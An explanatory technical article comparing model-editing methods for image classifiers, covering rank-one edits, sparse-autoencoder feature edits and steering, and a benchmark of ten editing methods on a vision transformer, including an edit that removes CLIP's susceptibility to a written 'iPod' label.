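# Comparing model-editing methods for convolutional and transformer image classifiers: what sparse-feature edits can and cannot change

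## What it means to edit a trained image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that turns an image's pixels into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "church" or "golf ball". Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes those scores. Model editing means changing what a trained network does on some chosen inputs without retraining it from scratch.

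People usually edit a classifier because it has learned an unintended rule. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2021) gives the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them on pastures. The standard remedy is to collect new photographs, such as cows on beaches, and train the model further. This is laborious, and even carefully collected data can leave the model with an unintended rule. An edit changes the rule directly. Edits can also adjust classifiers that already work well. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), short for Sparse Autoencoder-Latent Vector Editing, weakens or strengthens visual concepts in such classifiers.

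### From pixels to logits

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters across the image and output a feature map, a grid in which every position holds a vector with one number per filter. Each later layer does the same to the feature map before it. At the end the network averages over all positions, which leaves a single vector x of 512 numbers, the penultimate activation. A last linear layer then computes

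zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit of class i, its raw score before the scores become probabilities. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection from the large ImageNet collection, this final layer has only 10 × 512 = 5,120 weights.

A vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, of 768 numbers in the "Base" model, and the network adds a second vector to it that marks the patch's position. The network also puts an extra token, [CLS], which corresponds to no patch, at the front of the sequence.

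All 197 tokens then pass through twelve blocks, each with two parts. The first part is attention, which has twelve heads per block. For every token, each head computes a weighted average over information from all the tokens, with larger weights for those that match that token better, so attention moves information from one part of the image to another. The second part is the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector. After the last block, the network keeps only the final vector of the [CLS] token. This vector is the penultimate activation of a ViT, and a linear layer like the one in ResNet-18 turns it into logits.

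Where an edit acts in the network limits what it can do. Row i of the last layer's weight matrix affects only the logit of class i. A filter in the middle of a ResNet, or a feed-forward layer in the middle of a ViT, feeds into every logit. Flovik describes this as the difference between changing how a network combines concepts and changing how it forms them.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

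*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each of the three properties that people want from an edit. In the notation used here, f(x; θ) is the class that a network with weights θ assigns to image x, and θ′ denotes the edited weights. For example, a photo app might label a picture x of a volleyball as a basketball, a mistake that Yang and colleagues found in a ViT, and the developers might edit its classifier using that one picture and its correct label y.

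Reliability means that the edited model gives the intended label for the picture the developers used to make the edit, so f(x; θ′) = y. The user who complained opens the same photo and now gets the label "volleyball".

Generalization means that f(x′; θ′) = y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in N(x, y), the set of neighbours of the example. Neighbours are images with a similar meaning that were not used in the edit. The edited classifier should also label a photo from a different match, with a different ball and players, as "volleyball".

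Locality means that f(x′; θ′) = f(x′; θ) for every image x′ outside N(x, y). For example, the user's pictures of dogs, birthday cakes and actual basketballs keep the labels they had before the edit.

Reliability is easy to achieve alone, but the other two criteria are in tension. A network that answers "volleyball" to everything passes the first two tests perfectly on this example, and an unedited network has perfect locality. The results also depend heavily on the border of N(x, y), which people must choose based on what the edit was for. Images just outside that border are the hard cases. Papers on language models, including Park, Kim and Jo's *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (2025), use "efficacy" and "specificity" for what Yang and colleagues call reliability and locality. These papers test specificity on such near misses, using questions about a different subject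 whose answer should have stayed the same.

The locality formula compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's, not with the correct labels. If the original model mistook a wolf for a husky, an unrelated edit should leave that mistake in place. Image experiments often report accuracy on the other classes instead, which is a weaker check because accuracy stays the same when an edit introduces as many errors as it fixes. The formulas also assume that an edit starts from one example with one correct label. Edits meant to suppress a class, as in many of Flovik's experiments, have no such label. The nearest equivalents to the formulas' measures are how far accuracy on that class falls across unseen test images and how little the other classes are affected.

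### Four ways to change the behaviour

The simplest edit is fine-tuning, which resumes training by gradient descent on the new example. Santurkar and colleagues distinguish local fine-tuning, which trains a single layer, from global fine-tuning, which also trains every layer between that one and the output. One image only weakly constrains millions of weights, so the network can fit it in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the concept the editor had in mind. Yang and colleagues therefore warn of overfitting. Some versions of fine-tuning limit how much each weight can change, and others train only a small subset of the weights.

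A hypernetwork is a second network that predicts the weight change. Its designers train it beforehand on many sample edits so that it can take a new example and output an update directly. Yang and colleagues describe two such editors from work on language models. KnowledgeEditor starts from the features that the example produces in the model. MEND starts from the gradient, the list of changes that one step of fine-tuning would make, and transforms it into a better update. Using a hypernetwork shifts computation from editing to training, and the result depends on whether the sample edits resembled the real ones. Yang and colleagues' own method uses a hypernetwork only to choose which weights to fine-tune.

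External memories leave θ unchanged. They store corrections alongside the model, and a gate checks whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored correction. If it does, the correction overrides the model's answer. SERAC and GRACE, both from work on language models, use a yes-or-no gate of this kind. Corrections stored this way are easy to undo, but they work only as well as the gate does, and they become harder to manage as they accumulate.

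Component removal, or ablation, sets the output of part of the network, such as a neuron, a whole filter or an attention head, to zero. Researchers have mostly done this to find out what a part contributes, but they can also keep the damaged network as the edited one. Flovik objects that removal is coarse, because a part is either kept or removed entirely, and a filter that helps to recognise churches may also help with something else.

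### The rank-one edit

A rank-one edit can change the weights in far fewer ways than fine-tuning can. It adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to a weight matrix, and in the simplest case a formula gives both vectors without any training.

The idea rests on work from the 1970s that treated a matrix as a memory. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied it to image-generating networks and could, for example, make trees grow out of church towers in every picture a network produced. A linear layer with weight matrix W maps an input vector k, called the key, to an output vector v = Wk, called the value. In a convolutional layer, the key might be the feature-map vector at a position where the image shows snow. In the last layer of a classifier, the key is the penultimate activation of the whole image and the value is its logits, ignoring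 biases.

If all keys were orthonormal, the matrix W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ would return every value exactly, and one could add another such key-value pair without affecting the old ones. Real keys overlap, so changing the value for one key also changes the outputs for others, and the problem is to keep those side effects small.

Suppose the key k should produce a new value v* in place of Wk. Let Δ be the change in the weights, so that W′ = W + Δ and Δk = v* − Wk. Many matrices satisfy this condition. The sensible choice among them is the one that least disturbs the outputs for the other keys kᵢ, which means minimising

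Σᵢ ‖Δkᵢ‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), with C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ.

The matrix C holds the second-order statistics of the other keys: how large each coordinate tends to be, and which coordinates tend to be large together. A vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the condition on k turns the minimisation into the equation ΔC = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this back into the condition gives Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and therefore

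W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Bau and colleagues derive the same update direction from a slightly different starting point. They assume that the trained W is the best least-squares fit to its old key-value pairs, and then look for the matrix that best fits those pairs while also storing the new one. Under that assumption, the extra error on the old pairs is exactly the sum minimised above, so the two problems have the same solution.

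The column v* − Wk is what the edit adds to the output, and the row determines how much of it each input receives. For another key k′, the output moves by v* − Wk times the factor

s(k′) = (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which equals 1 when k′ is k itself. A toy case shows the effect of C. Let keys have two coordinates, and let the other keys be spread mostly along the first, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Edit the key (1, 1). A common sort of key, (1, 0), then has s ≈ 0.01 and barely moves. With the identity matrix in place of C the same key has s = 0.5, so half of the intended change lands on it.

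C shields inputs like those in the sample that supplied the statistics, but it pushes the change into directions that the sample hardly contains. In the same example, a key along the rare direction, (0, 1), has s ≈ 0.99 with C and only 0.5 without it. This is often what the editor wants. If the rare direction distinguishes wooden wheels from ordinary ones, the edit should go there. But inputs that were missing from the sample get no protection, and testing on data from the same source will not detect the harm.

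With C replaced by the identity, the formula shrinks to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖².

This is the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of squared changes, and it ignores which keys actually occur. It shifts the output for every input in proportion to that input's overlap with k, including the part of k shared by all images. ResNet-18 will always have such a shared part, because its penultimate activations are never negative and so almost no two images give orthogonal vectors. The simpler formula needs no sample of other keys, whereas inverting C for a 512-dimensional activation requires at least 512 linearly independent keys. Flovik uses the identity version when he compares SALVE with a rank-one edit.

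These formulas hold for a linear layer. When nonlinear steps follow the multiplication, as in most convolutional layers, Bau and colleagues keep the row direction C⁻¹k fixed and search for the column by gradient descent. Santurkar and colleagues adopted this version for classifiers.

The same idea has been used most widely on text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the closed formula to write single facts into a feed-forward layer of a language model, estimating C from Wikipedia text. They named the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented MEMIT, which solves for thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

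### Sparse features, permanent edits and steering

A rank-one edit needs an example and a new value for it. A sparse-feature edit instead needs a list of directions in the network's activations that correspond to recognisable things, a church tower or the dimples of a golf ball, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding them. It is a small separate network that works on the activations of the classifier and leaves the classifier alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector x of M numbers into a code z of d numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code as x̂ = Dz + b. Flovik trains both parts by minimising

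L = ‖A − Â‖² + λ‖Z‖₁.

Each row of A holds the activations for one training image, and the matching rows of Â and Z hold their reconstruction and code. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between A and Â. The second is an ℓ1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all code entries. This penalty grows at the same rate whether an entry is large or small, so training pushes entries that contribute little towards zero, and each image's code comes to rely on a few entries. A larger λ gives sparser codes and a worse reconstruction. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. For instance, a top-k SAE keeps only the k largest entries.

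The loss does not use class labels. Someone has to discover after training that a particular entry is associated with churches, either by comparing the classes' average codes or by looking at the images that activate that entry.

A sparse feature is one entry of the code together with its column in the decoder matrix D. Column l has M numbers, one for each coordinate of the activation. When entry l rises by one, the decoder adds the j-th number in the column to coordinate j of its output. Increasing a "church" feature therefore changes 512 numbers in a ResNet-18, or 768 in a ViT-Base.

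Flovik's encoder is purely linear, so code entries can be negative, and moving along one of these columns may weaken a concept when one expected to strengthen it. The length of a column is also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling a column and halving the matching code entries leaves the reconstruction unchanged while lowering the penalty. Unless training limits that length, an edit strength that suits one autoencoder may not suit another.

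A sparse-feature edit uses a column of the autoencoder's decoder to determine which stored weights to change and by how much. SALVE scales weights in the classifier's final layer, most strongly at the coordinates where the column has large entries. The edited classifier doesn't need the autoencoder to run, and it has the same size and speed as the original.

Steering uses the same columns while the model runs. A hook, a piece of code that intercepts the output of a layer, replaces the activation h of each incoming image with

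h̃ = h + Σₗ βₗ D[:, l]

where the sum runs over the chosen features, D[:, l] is the column of feature l and βₗ sets its strength. The stored weights stay as they were, and the original model is back as soon as the operator removes the hook.

A permanent edit is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weight file gets the edited model, and an auditor can examine one fixed object. Flovik gives this as the reason to prefer permanent edits where rules require a verifiable model state or where a deployed system has no room for extra modules. Steering takes effect only where its hook is running, but the operator can change its strength for each image.

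The two are closer in what they can do than this contrast suggests. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, adding a vector u to the input gives

W(h + u) + b = Wh + (b + Wu).

Steering with a fixed vector u just before the last layer shifts the logits of every image by the same amount, Wu, where W is that layer's weight matrix. This is the same as changing the layer's biases, so saving the new biases would make the steering permanent. An edit like SALVE's scales the weights instead, so its effect depends on the activation. It hardly changes the logits of an image whose activation is near zero at the affected coordinates.

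## Rewriting a concept in a convolutional classifier with one example image

The rank-one edit came to image classifiers from image generators, where Bau and colleagues tested it against fine-tuning. Their results explain why people wanted to try it elsewhere. In one test, they replaced the domes on generated churches with pointed spires. The rank-one edit correctly changed 92% of the dome pixels, compared with 81% for training the same layer without restricting the direction of the change and 41% for fine-tuning the whole generator. It also disturbed the rest of the picture far less, with a perceptual difference outside the domes of 0.02, against 0.29 for the unrestricted layer and 0.36 for full fine-tuning. The rank-one edit was less effective at producing more smiling faces. It raised the share from 78% to 84%, while training the unrestricted layer raised it to 91% but did several times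 more damage outside the mouth.

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues tried to remove the stock-photo watermarks that the church generator had learned from its training data. In 1,000 generated images, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Setting 30 text-related units to zero removed all those in the middle but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left four and began to distort the churches. They then took one image in which zeroing 30 units had worked and used it as the target for a rank-one edit. After that edit, none of the 1,000 images had a visible watermark, so the narrower edit generalized better than zeroing the units.

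David Bau and Antonio Torralba, who co-wrote that paper, worked with Santurkar and colleagues to extend the method to classifiers in 2021. Direct editing of classifiers began with their paper, which dealt with convolutional networks. Later work has mostly moved to vision transformers.

### From a pair of images to a new weight matrix

Santurkar and colleagues specify a classifier's new behaviour with two images that differ in a single concept. A classifier outputs only scores, so an editor can't point to the picture they want, as they could with a generator.

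Suppose a network recognises vehicles on bare roads but often fails when snow covers the road. The user takes a photograph x of a car on a bare road and makes a copy x′ in which the road has the texture of snow. A mask marks the road pixels, and only those pixels change.

The user then picks a convolutional layer and runs both images through the network. The keys are the altered copy's activations just before the layer, and the values are the original photograph's activations just after it, at the same positions in the feature map. The edit should make the layer map the snowy-road keys to the bare-road values. If it did so exactly, every later layer would receive the same input as for the original photograph, and the network would give the same answer for both images.

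The weight change has the rank-one form described earlier, with its row fixed in advance. What remains is to find, by gradient descent, the column Λ that minimises

Σₚ ‖vₚ − f(kₚ; W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ)‖²

where p runs over positions in the feature map, kₚ comes from the altered copy, vₚ comes from the original, and f is the layer including its nonlinear steps. The vector d is the leading direction of the snowy keys, and C is the same matrix of key statistics as before.

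Fixing the row removes most of the freedom to overfit. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights, has 512 input channels, 512 output channels and three-by-three filters, for a total of 2,359,296 weights. If the layer is treated as a memory, as Bau and colleagues do, the column has only 512 × 9 = 4,608 numbers. The procedure also never uses the label "car". It specifies that snow on the ground should count as road, and leaves everything the network has learned about roads and cars unchanged.

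The remaining choice is whether p should cover only the masked region or the whole image. Bau and colleagues had concentrated on the concept's region, but Santurkar and colleagues compared the two options for classifiers and got better results with the whole image.

The likely reason is that a change of texture spreads beyond the mask as it passes through several layers. Each input vector to the last convolutional layer of VGG16 depends on a 164-by-164-pixel window of the 224-by-224 image. Snow on the road therefore also changes the keys at the car and the sky, and constraining only the masked region leaves those positions uncorrected. Positions that the snow hardly affects are useful too. Their keys are nearly the same in both images and their target values are the original ones, so a column that also affects them increases the loss.

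### Vehicles on snow

Santurkar and colleagues used this procedure to map "snowy road" to "road" in a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The edit helped on the test images, which were real photographs of vehicles on snow from Flickr. The altered copy only imitates snow, so an edit could easily have fit the imitation without helping on real snow.

The edit might reduce accuracy on other images that contain snow. Santurkar and colleagues tested this on 246 ImageNet test images with snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% before the edit to 91.05% after it, or from 227 correct images to 224.

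This is a good test of locality because it uses the images that the edit is most likely to harm. Most ImageNet pictures contain no snow, so measuring accuracy on the full test set would have diluted any harm. A net loss of three images is too small to establish that the edit generally does harm, since another sample of snowy pictures could easily have shown no loss. But the edit may have broken more than three answers, because a net figure offsets broken answers with corrected ones.

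### Written words that mislead CLIP

The second edit dealt with a more unusual mistake, made by OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on images and their captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. To classify an image, one turns each class name into a vector with the text encoder and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Using a new list of classes requires no further training.

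CLIP also responds to words in the picture. A typographic attack exploits this by adding a written word that names the wrong class, which takes only pen and paper. In the best-known example, from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP labels an apple as an iPod when the apple has a handwritten "iPod" note on it.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that it was learning to read and suggesting attacks that add text to an image. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that these attacks worked. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces CLIP's vulnerability to them to units in the image encoder that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs drawn over a photo of a dog can make CLIP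 classify the dog as a piggy bank. The same abstraction helps CLIP recognise sketches and cartoons, so one can't simply remove it.

Santurkar and colleagues edited a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. They mapped the text "iPod" to a blank area, taking the keys from an image with the word and the values from the same image without it. After the edit, the model made none of the errors that the word had caused.

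That is the best possible result on this test, but the test covers only one word. The edit stores a new output for the features that the written word "iPod" produces, and a note saying "pizza" produces different features. How well the edit protects against the "pizza" note depends on how much the two sets of features overlap.

Typographic attacks still affect models newer than those on which people first found them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average under such attacks. It also cites work that traces the effect in CLIP's vision transformers to particular attention heads in the later layers, which pass information about the text to the [CLS] token. *Dyslexify* (Hufe and colleagues, 2025), a defence that followed this finding, searches for the responsible heads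 using their attention weights. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes that search as increasingly noisy in deeper models and proposes one based on sparse features and causal attribution. These defences target the whole mechanism for reading text. The 2021 edit is narrower because it changes the response to only one piece of text, but it leaves the model able to read other words where that is useful.

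### Many concepts at once, and the comparison with fine-tuning

Two hand-picked edits can't show how reliable the method is, so Santurkar and colleagues built a large synthetic test. A segmentation model finds a concept, such as "mountain", in ImageNet pictures, and a style-transfer model repaints it in a new style, such as fall colours. Each pair of concept and style is one editing task and requires no new photographs.

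The examples for an edit come from one target class, but the test covers both that class and other classes whose pictures contain the same concept. If the edit teaches the network to treat a wooden wheel as a wheel, the network should also get better at recognizing other wheeled vehicles. It should get worse at recognizing them if it learns only that pictures with wooden wheels are cars.

With three examples, the rank-one edit reduced errors in the other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Local and global fine-tuning both corrected errors in the target class but usually added errors in the other classes.

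The methods' different objectives may explain this difference. Fine-tuning uses the altered image with its class label, and the easiest way to get three pictures of cars with wooden wheels classified as "car" may be to associate wood with cars. The rank-one edit matches features inside the network and uses no class label that could become associated with the new texture.

Santurkar and colleagues chose hyperparameters for this comparison under the limit that an edit could lower the model's overall accuracy by at most 0.25%. Without such a limit, a method could score best by making large changes that ruin the model's other predictions. But the limit applies to average accuracy, so the damage can still be concentrated in a few classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so a drop of a quarter of a percentage point is 125 more errors, enough to misclassify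 every picture in two classes. The check on snowy pictures shows much more about where the damage falls, but it exists for only one edit.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, repeated the snow task and the synthetic tasks on VGG16 and a vision transformer, and their variants help separate the possible reasons for the rank-one edit's advantage. One variant matches the features of the two images, as the rank-one edit does, but can change every weight in the layer. Neither method uses labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of restricting the weight change. On ImageNet pictures corrupted with blur or bad weather, VGG16 models with the rank-one edit lost less accuracy than models with the unrestricted version at every strength of corruption, so the restriction helps even without labels.

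Another variant keeps the rank low without using the C-derived row direction. Brown and colleagues conclude that low rank alone explains some of the original method's success. But this variant's gains held up poorly when they corrupted the test images for the edited task, so I would not drop C on the basis of those gains.

 

Every edit that Brown and colleagues tried made the networks less robust to some degree. They also show a simple way to apply an edit partially, which is to replace the original weights W and edited weights W′ with (1 − t)W + tW′ for some t between 0 and 1. For a rank-one edit, this multiplies the column by t. On the snow task, VGG16's ImageNet accuracy fell along a roughly concave curve as its accuracy on snowy vehicles rose, so a partial edit kept a larger share of the full edit's gain on snowy vehicles than of its loss on ImageNet.

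### What the user has to know

The method needs little data, but Yang and colleagues point out that the user must know the new visual concept, where it is in the image, and which familiar concept should replace it. All three are clear in the snow example, but none is clear when the photo app labels a volleyball as a basketball. The complaint is about a wrong label, but the cause might be the colour of the ball, the sports hall or the players' posture, and each would need a different mask and a different replacement.

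A correct diagnosis can still lead to an edit whose rule is too broad. Snow is incidental to a bus, but it helps identify a snowplow or a dog sled. If an edit makes the classifier treat snow as road, and generalizes well, it removes evidence needed to recognize those classes. Better statistics in C or a more careful mask will not solve this, because the problem is the rule itself. The user has to identify the classes that depend on the concept before making the edit, and test them separately afterwards.

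In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) further object that, in edits for new environments, the key for a new kind of scene may lie outside the span of the keys used to compute C. The update then cannot properly separate the new key from the old associations. They prefer to repair faults that the training data already contained, such as a planted trigger patch that switches the label, because the statistics can then include the faulty inputs.

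The objection is limited in its strict form. The formula requires C to be invertible, so the old keys span the whole space and no new key can lie outside it. The more serious problem in practice is that a new key may point mostly in directions that the old keys barely cover, where C protects least.

Editing methods have usually changed the last convolutional layer, but when Yang, Akhtar and colleagues repaired the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, the results varied considerably. They therefore choose the layer by estimating beforehand how much an edit at each one would help. To do this, they follow the path from the faulty image to its clean version, attribute the change in the prediction to the features of each layer, and project those attributions onto the direction in which the rank-one edit can act. The user still has to supply the clean version of the image.

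### The same two tasks on vision transformers

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, applied the snow and iPod tasks to three CLIP vision transformers. One baseline, which they credit to Santurkar and colleagues, trains part of the last block to match the features of altered images to those of clean ones, but without the original method's rank-one constraint. On snowy objects, it raised average accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Kim and Do's own method computes a direction for snow from average penultimate activations and trains the weights to remove it. It did better than the baseline by 0.7 to 3.7 points, a margin much smaller than the differences in accuracy between classes.

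Ordinary retraining with labels barely changed average accuracy on the two smaller models, bringing it to 55.8%. The standard deviation across classes was about 48 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so accuracy must have been nearly perfect on some classes and near zero on others. Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff between classes with fine-tuning. But on the largest model, retraining reached 75.3%, slightly above the feature-matching baseline, so retraining does not always have this problem.

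Feature matching raised the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 on the typographic attack from 48.9% to 97.7%. The unedited model reached only 75.0% on the same objects without any text. The edit must therefore have both cancelled the effect of the written word and moved the images towards their correct classes.

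## Ten editing methods compared on one vision transformer

In 2024, Yang and colleagues published the first broad comparison of editing methods on vision transformers. They tested ten methods, nine from earlier work, mostly on language models, and one of their own. All ten can start from just a misclassified image and its correct label, which is usually all that a complaint about a classifier includes. The snow and iPod edits also needed a diagnosis and a clean image. Yang and colleagues corrected one misclassified image at a time and measured how each correction affected the classification of other images. Their main test model was a ViT-B/16, the Base-size network with 16-pixel patches described earlier, trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

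### Finding mistakes of the same kind

Testing generalization requires many images that the network misclassifies in the same way. To find them, Yang and colleagues collected unlabelled photographs from Flickr and classified them with both the ViT-B/16 and a stronger network of the same design that was initialized with CLIP's weights. They kept the photographs for which the two predictions were furthest apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They used the stronger network's prediction as the proposed label, and two members of the team checked it.

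The search produced 2,354 photographs in 16 groups. The photographs in each group share the same correct class and the same wrong prediction. For example, one group has 123 volleyballs that the ViT classified as basketballs, and another has 410 jeeps that it classified as half-tracks. Two more groups contain synthetic images in an unfamiliar style. One has 860 oil paintings from 22 classes, and the other has 1,092 images of objects from 32 classes under stage lighting.

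A network of the same design classified these photographs correctly, so different weights can fix every one of these mistakes. The comparison leaves out mistakes that both networks make, which might be harder to edit. Some groups look more like ambiguous pictures than mistakes. The ViT answered "grocery store" for bananas, "lakeside" for fountains and "plate" for cheeseburgers, and one photograph could easily show both things in each pair. In those groups, an edit teaches the network which of the two to name.

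### Measuring locality on close calls

Yang and colleagues compute a group's generalization rate by editing the original network on one image, testing the edited network on all the others in the group, and repeating this for every image. The rate is the share of correct predictions across all these tests. The volleyball group has 123 images, which gives 123 × 122 = 15,006 predictions.

To test locality, they avoided ordinary ImageNet validation images because most are too easy to reveal damage. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. If a network gives the right dog breed 95% and the runner-up 2%, their logits differ by ln(0.95/0.02) ≈ 3.9, and an edit must close that gap to change the answer. If the probabilities are 40% and 36%, a shift of 0.11 is enough. An edit could therefore change every image's logits by 1 or 2 and still leave nearly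 all the easy answers unchanged.

The locality set consists of 2,071 images that the ViT-B/16 classified correctly, but with a gap of less than 0.05 between its two highest probabilities. They come from the validation sets of ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Because the original answers were all correct, accuracy on this set after an edit equals the share of answers that did not change.

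These locality rates come from a stress test. A rate of 85% means that an edit changed the answer on about 310 of the borderline images, and the loss on ordinary images would probably be much smaller. The rates are not comparable with the 0.25% limit that Santurkar and colleagues set on the ImageNet accuracy their edits could lose.

The test can also miss harm to a single class. With 1,000 classes, 2,071 images come to about two per class, so very few of them can show a real basketball. An edit that made the network call every basketball a volleyball would score perfectly on generalization in the volleyball group, where the correct answer is always "volleyball", and would fail on only a handful of the locality images. The check on 246 snowy pictures for the VGG16 edit covered this kind of harm, but it needed a separate set of images chosen for that edit. A benchmark for the volleyball edit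 would likewise need a set of basketball images.

### Which layers to edit

Editing methods for language models have mostly changed feed-forward layers. MEND edits the last three, and ROME edits one in the middle. To find the best place to edit a ViT, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three neighbouring layers at a time, from 1–3 up to 10–12, on 100 of the volleyball mistakes. They tested the feed-forward and attention layers separately.

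Editing feed-forward layers 8 to 10 gave the best trade-off between generalization and locality. Editing attention layers damaged locality, although *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2025) later found that attention influences a ViT's predictions more than feed-forward layers do.

The choice of layers seems to matter about as much as the choice of method. The plot of generalization rates in the layer search covers roughly 35% to 95%, while the later plot of the competing methods on the same volleyball group covers roughly 65% to 100%. Only some of the ten methods edited layers 8 to 10, which complicates the comparison.

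### Learning which weights to change

The six weight matrices in those three layers contain about 14.2 million weights, a sixth of the model. Yang and colleagues try to avoid overfitting by changing only the weights that matter for the image being edited. Editing methods from language models often look for where a network stores a fact and edit there, but locating a fact has not reliably predicted where an edit will work. Yang and colleagues instead select weights by whether changing them produces a successful edit.

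It does so with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights may change. For each of the six matrices, the mask has one entry per intermediate number of the feed-forward layer, for a total of 6 × 3,072 = 18,432 entries. Each entry controls a row or column of 768 weights.

A hypernetwork g with its own weights φ takes the ViT's features for an image x and outputs the mask m = g(x; φ). Its training has two levels. The inner level imitates an edit, with five steps of gradient descent starting from the original ViT weights θ₀:

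Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁)

θₜ = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δₜ, for t = 1, …, 5

Here Δ₀ = 0, η is the step size and ℓ is the loss on the example. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a weight whose mask entry is zero keeps its original value. The outer level then adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise

ℓ(θ₅) + λ‖m‖₀

over φ, where ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask and λ sets how much each of them costs. In words, the hypernetwork learns to pick a small set of weights with which five steps of fine-tuning repair the example. The ViT returns to θ₀ before the next example, and only φ carries over. No unrelated images enter the objective. The method relies on the small number of changed weights to protect locality.

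A binary mask has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training replaces its ones and zeros with a steep but smooth curve between them, and replaces the count with a sum. Training the hypernetwork takes about nine hours on a single GPU.

The training examples come from CutMix, which pastes a patch of an unrelated picture onto a photograph. The patches cover between about 5% and 33% of the image. A patch usually shifts the ViT's probabilities, and the practice edit should shift them back. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

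ℓ = Σ꜀ p꜀ log(p꜀ / q꜀)

where p꜀ is the original network's probability for class c on the clean photograph and q꜀ is the edited network's probability for the same class on the patched one. Like the snow edit, this uses a clean image and an altered copy. But the patches are random, and the two images only have to match in their final probabilities, so nobody has to name a concept or draw its outline.

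To correct a real mistake, the hypernetwork produces a mask for the misclassified image, and gradient descent trains the selected weights on the correct label. A threshold on the mask sets how many weights can change. At a threshold of zero, the method is ordinary fine-tuning of the three layers.

Yang and colleagues offer only empirical evidence that training on pasted patches helps with volleyballs or oil paintings, and the reason it helps isn't obvious. They also trained a hypernetwork on images altered by PGD, a procedure that searches for tiny pixel changes that flip the prediction. This hypernetwork did about as well, so the method doesn't seem to depend on how the training images are altered.

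### How the methods did

Most of the ten methods corrected the edited image almost every time. They differed in how they affected other images, as the table shows for the ViT-B/16.

| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All weights in feed-forward layers 8 to 10 | The learned mask with its threshold at zero: more generalization, less locality |
| ℓ2-regularized fine-tuning | The same layers, with a penalty on large changes | A worse trade-off than the learned mask |
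| KN (Knowledge Neurons) | Weights selected by integrated gradients, which estimate their influence on the prediction | Sparser edits gained locality and lost generalization; a worse trade-off than the learned mask |
| SPT | Weights selected by a related gradient measure | The same pattern as KN |
| T-Patcher | One new neuron in the last feed-forward layer | Generalization varied noticeably with the image used for the edit |
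| ROME | The second matrix of the last feed-forward layer | Limited promise on ViTs |
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to two matrices in every attention layer | Good locality, poor generalization |
| KE (KnowledgeEditor) and MEND | The last three feed-forward layers, with updates from a hypernetwork | Low locality on the photographs, poor generalization on the synthetic images |
| Learned mask | Selected rows and columns in feed-forward layers 8 to 10 | The best trade-off |

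Yang and colleagues report these results as curves, because several methods have a setting that trades generalization against locality. On the photographs, the curves lie between roughly 60% and 95% on both measures. The learned mask scores between roughly 78% and 95% for generalization and between 80% and 90% for locality. So even with the best method, correcting one photograph changed the answers on roughly 200 to 400 of the 2,071 close calls.

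Generalization varied widely across the 16 groups. For jeeps mistaken for half-tracks, it stayed near or above 75% with every method, while for rackets mistaken for volleyballs some results fell towards 20%. The average over the groups is therefore a poor predictor of how well an edit will generalize for a new kind of mistake.

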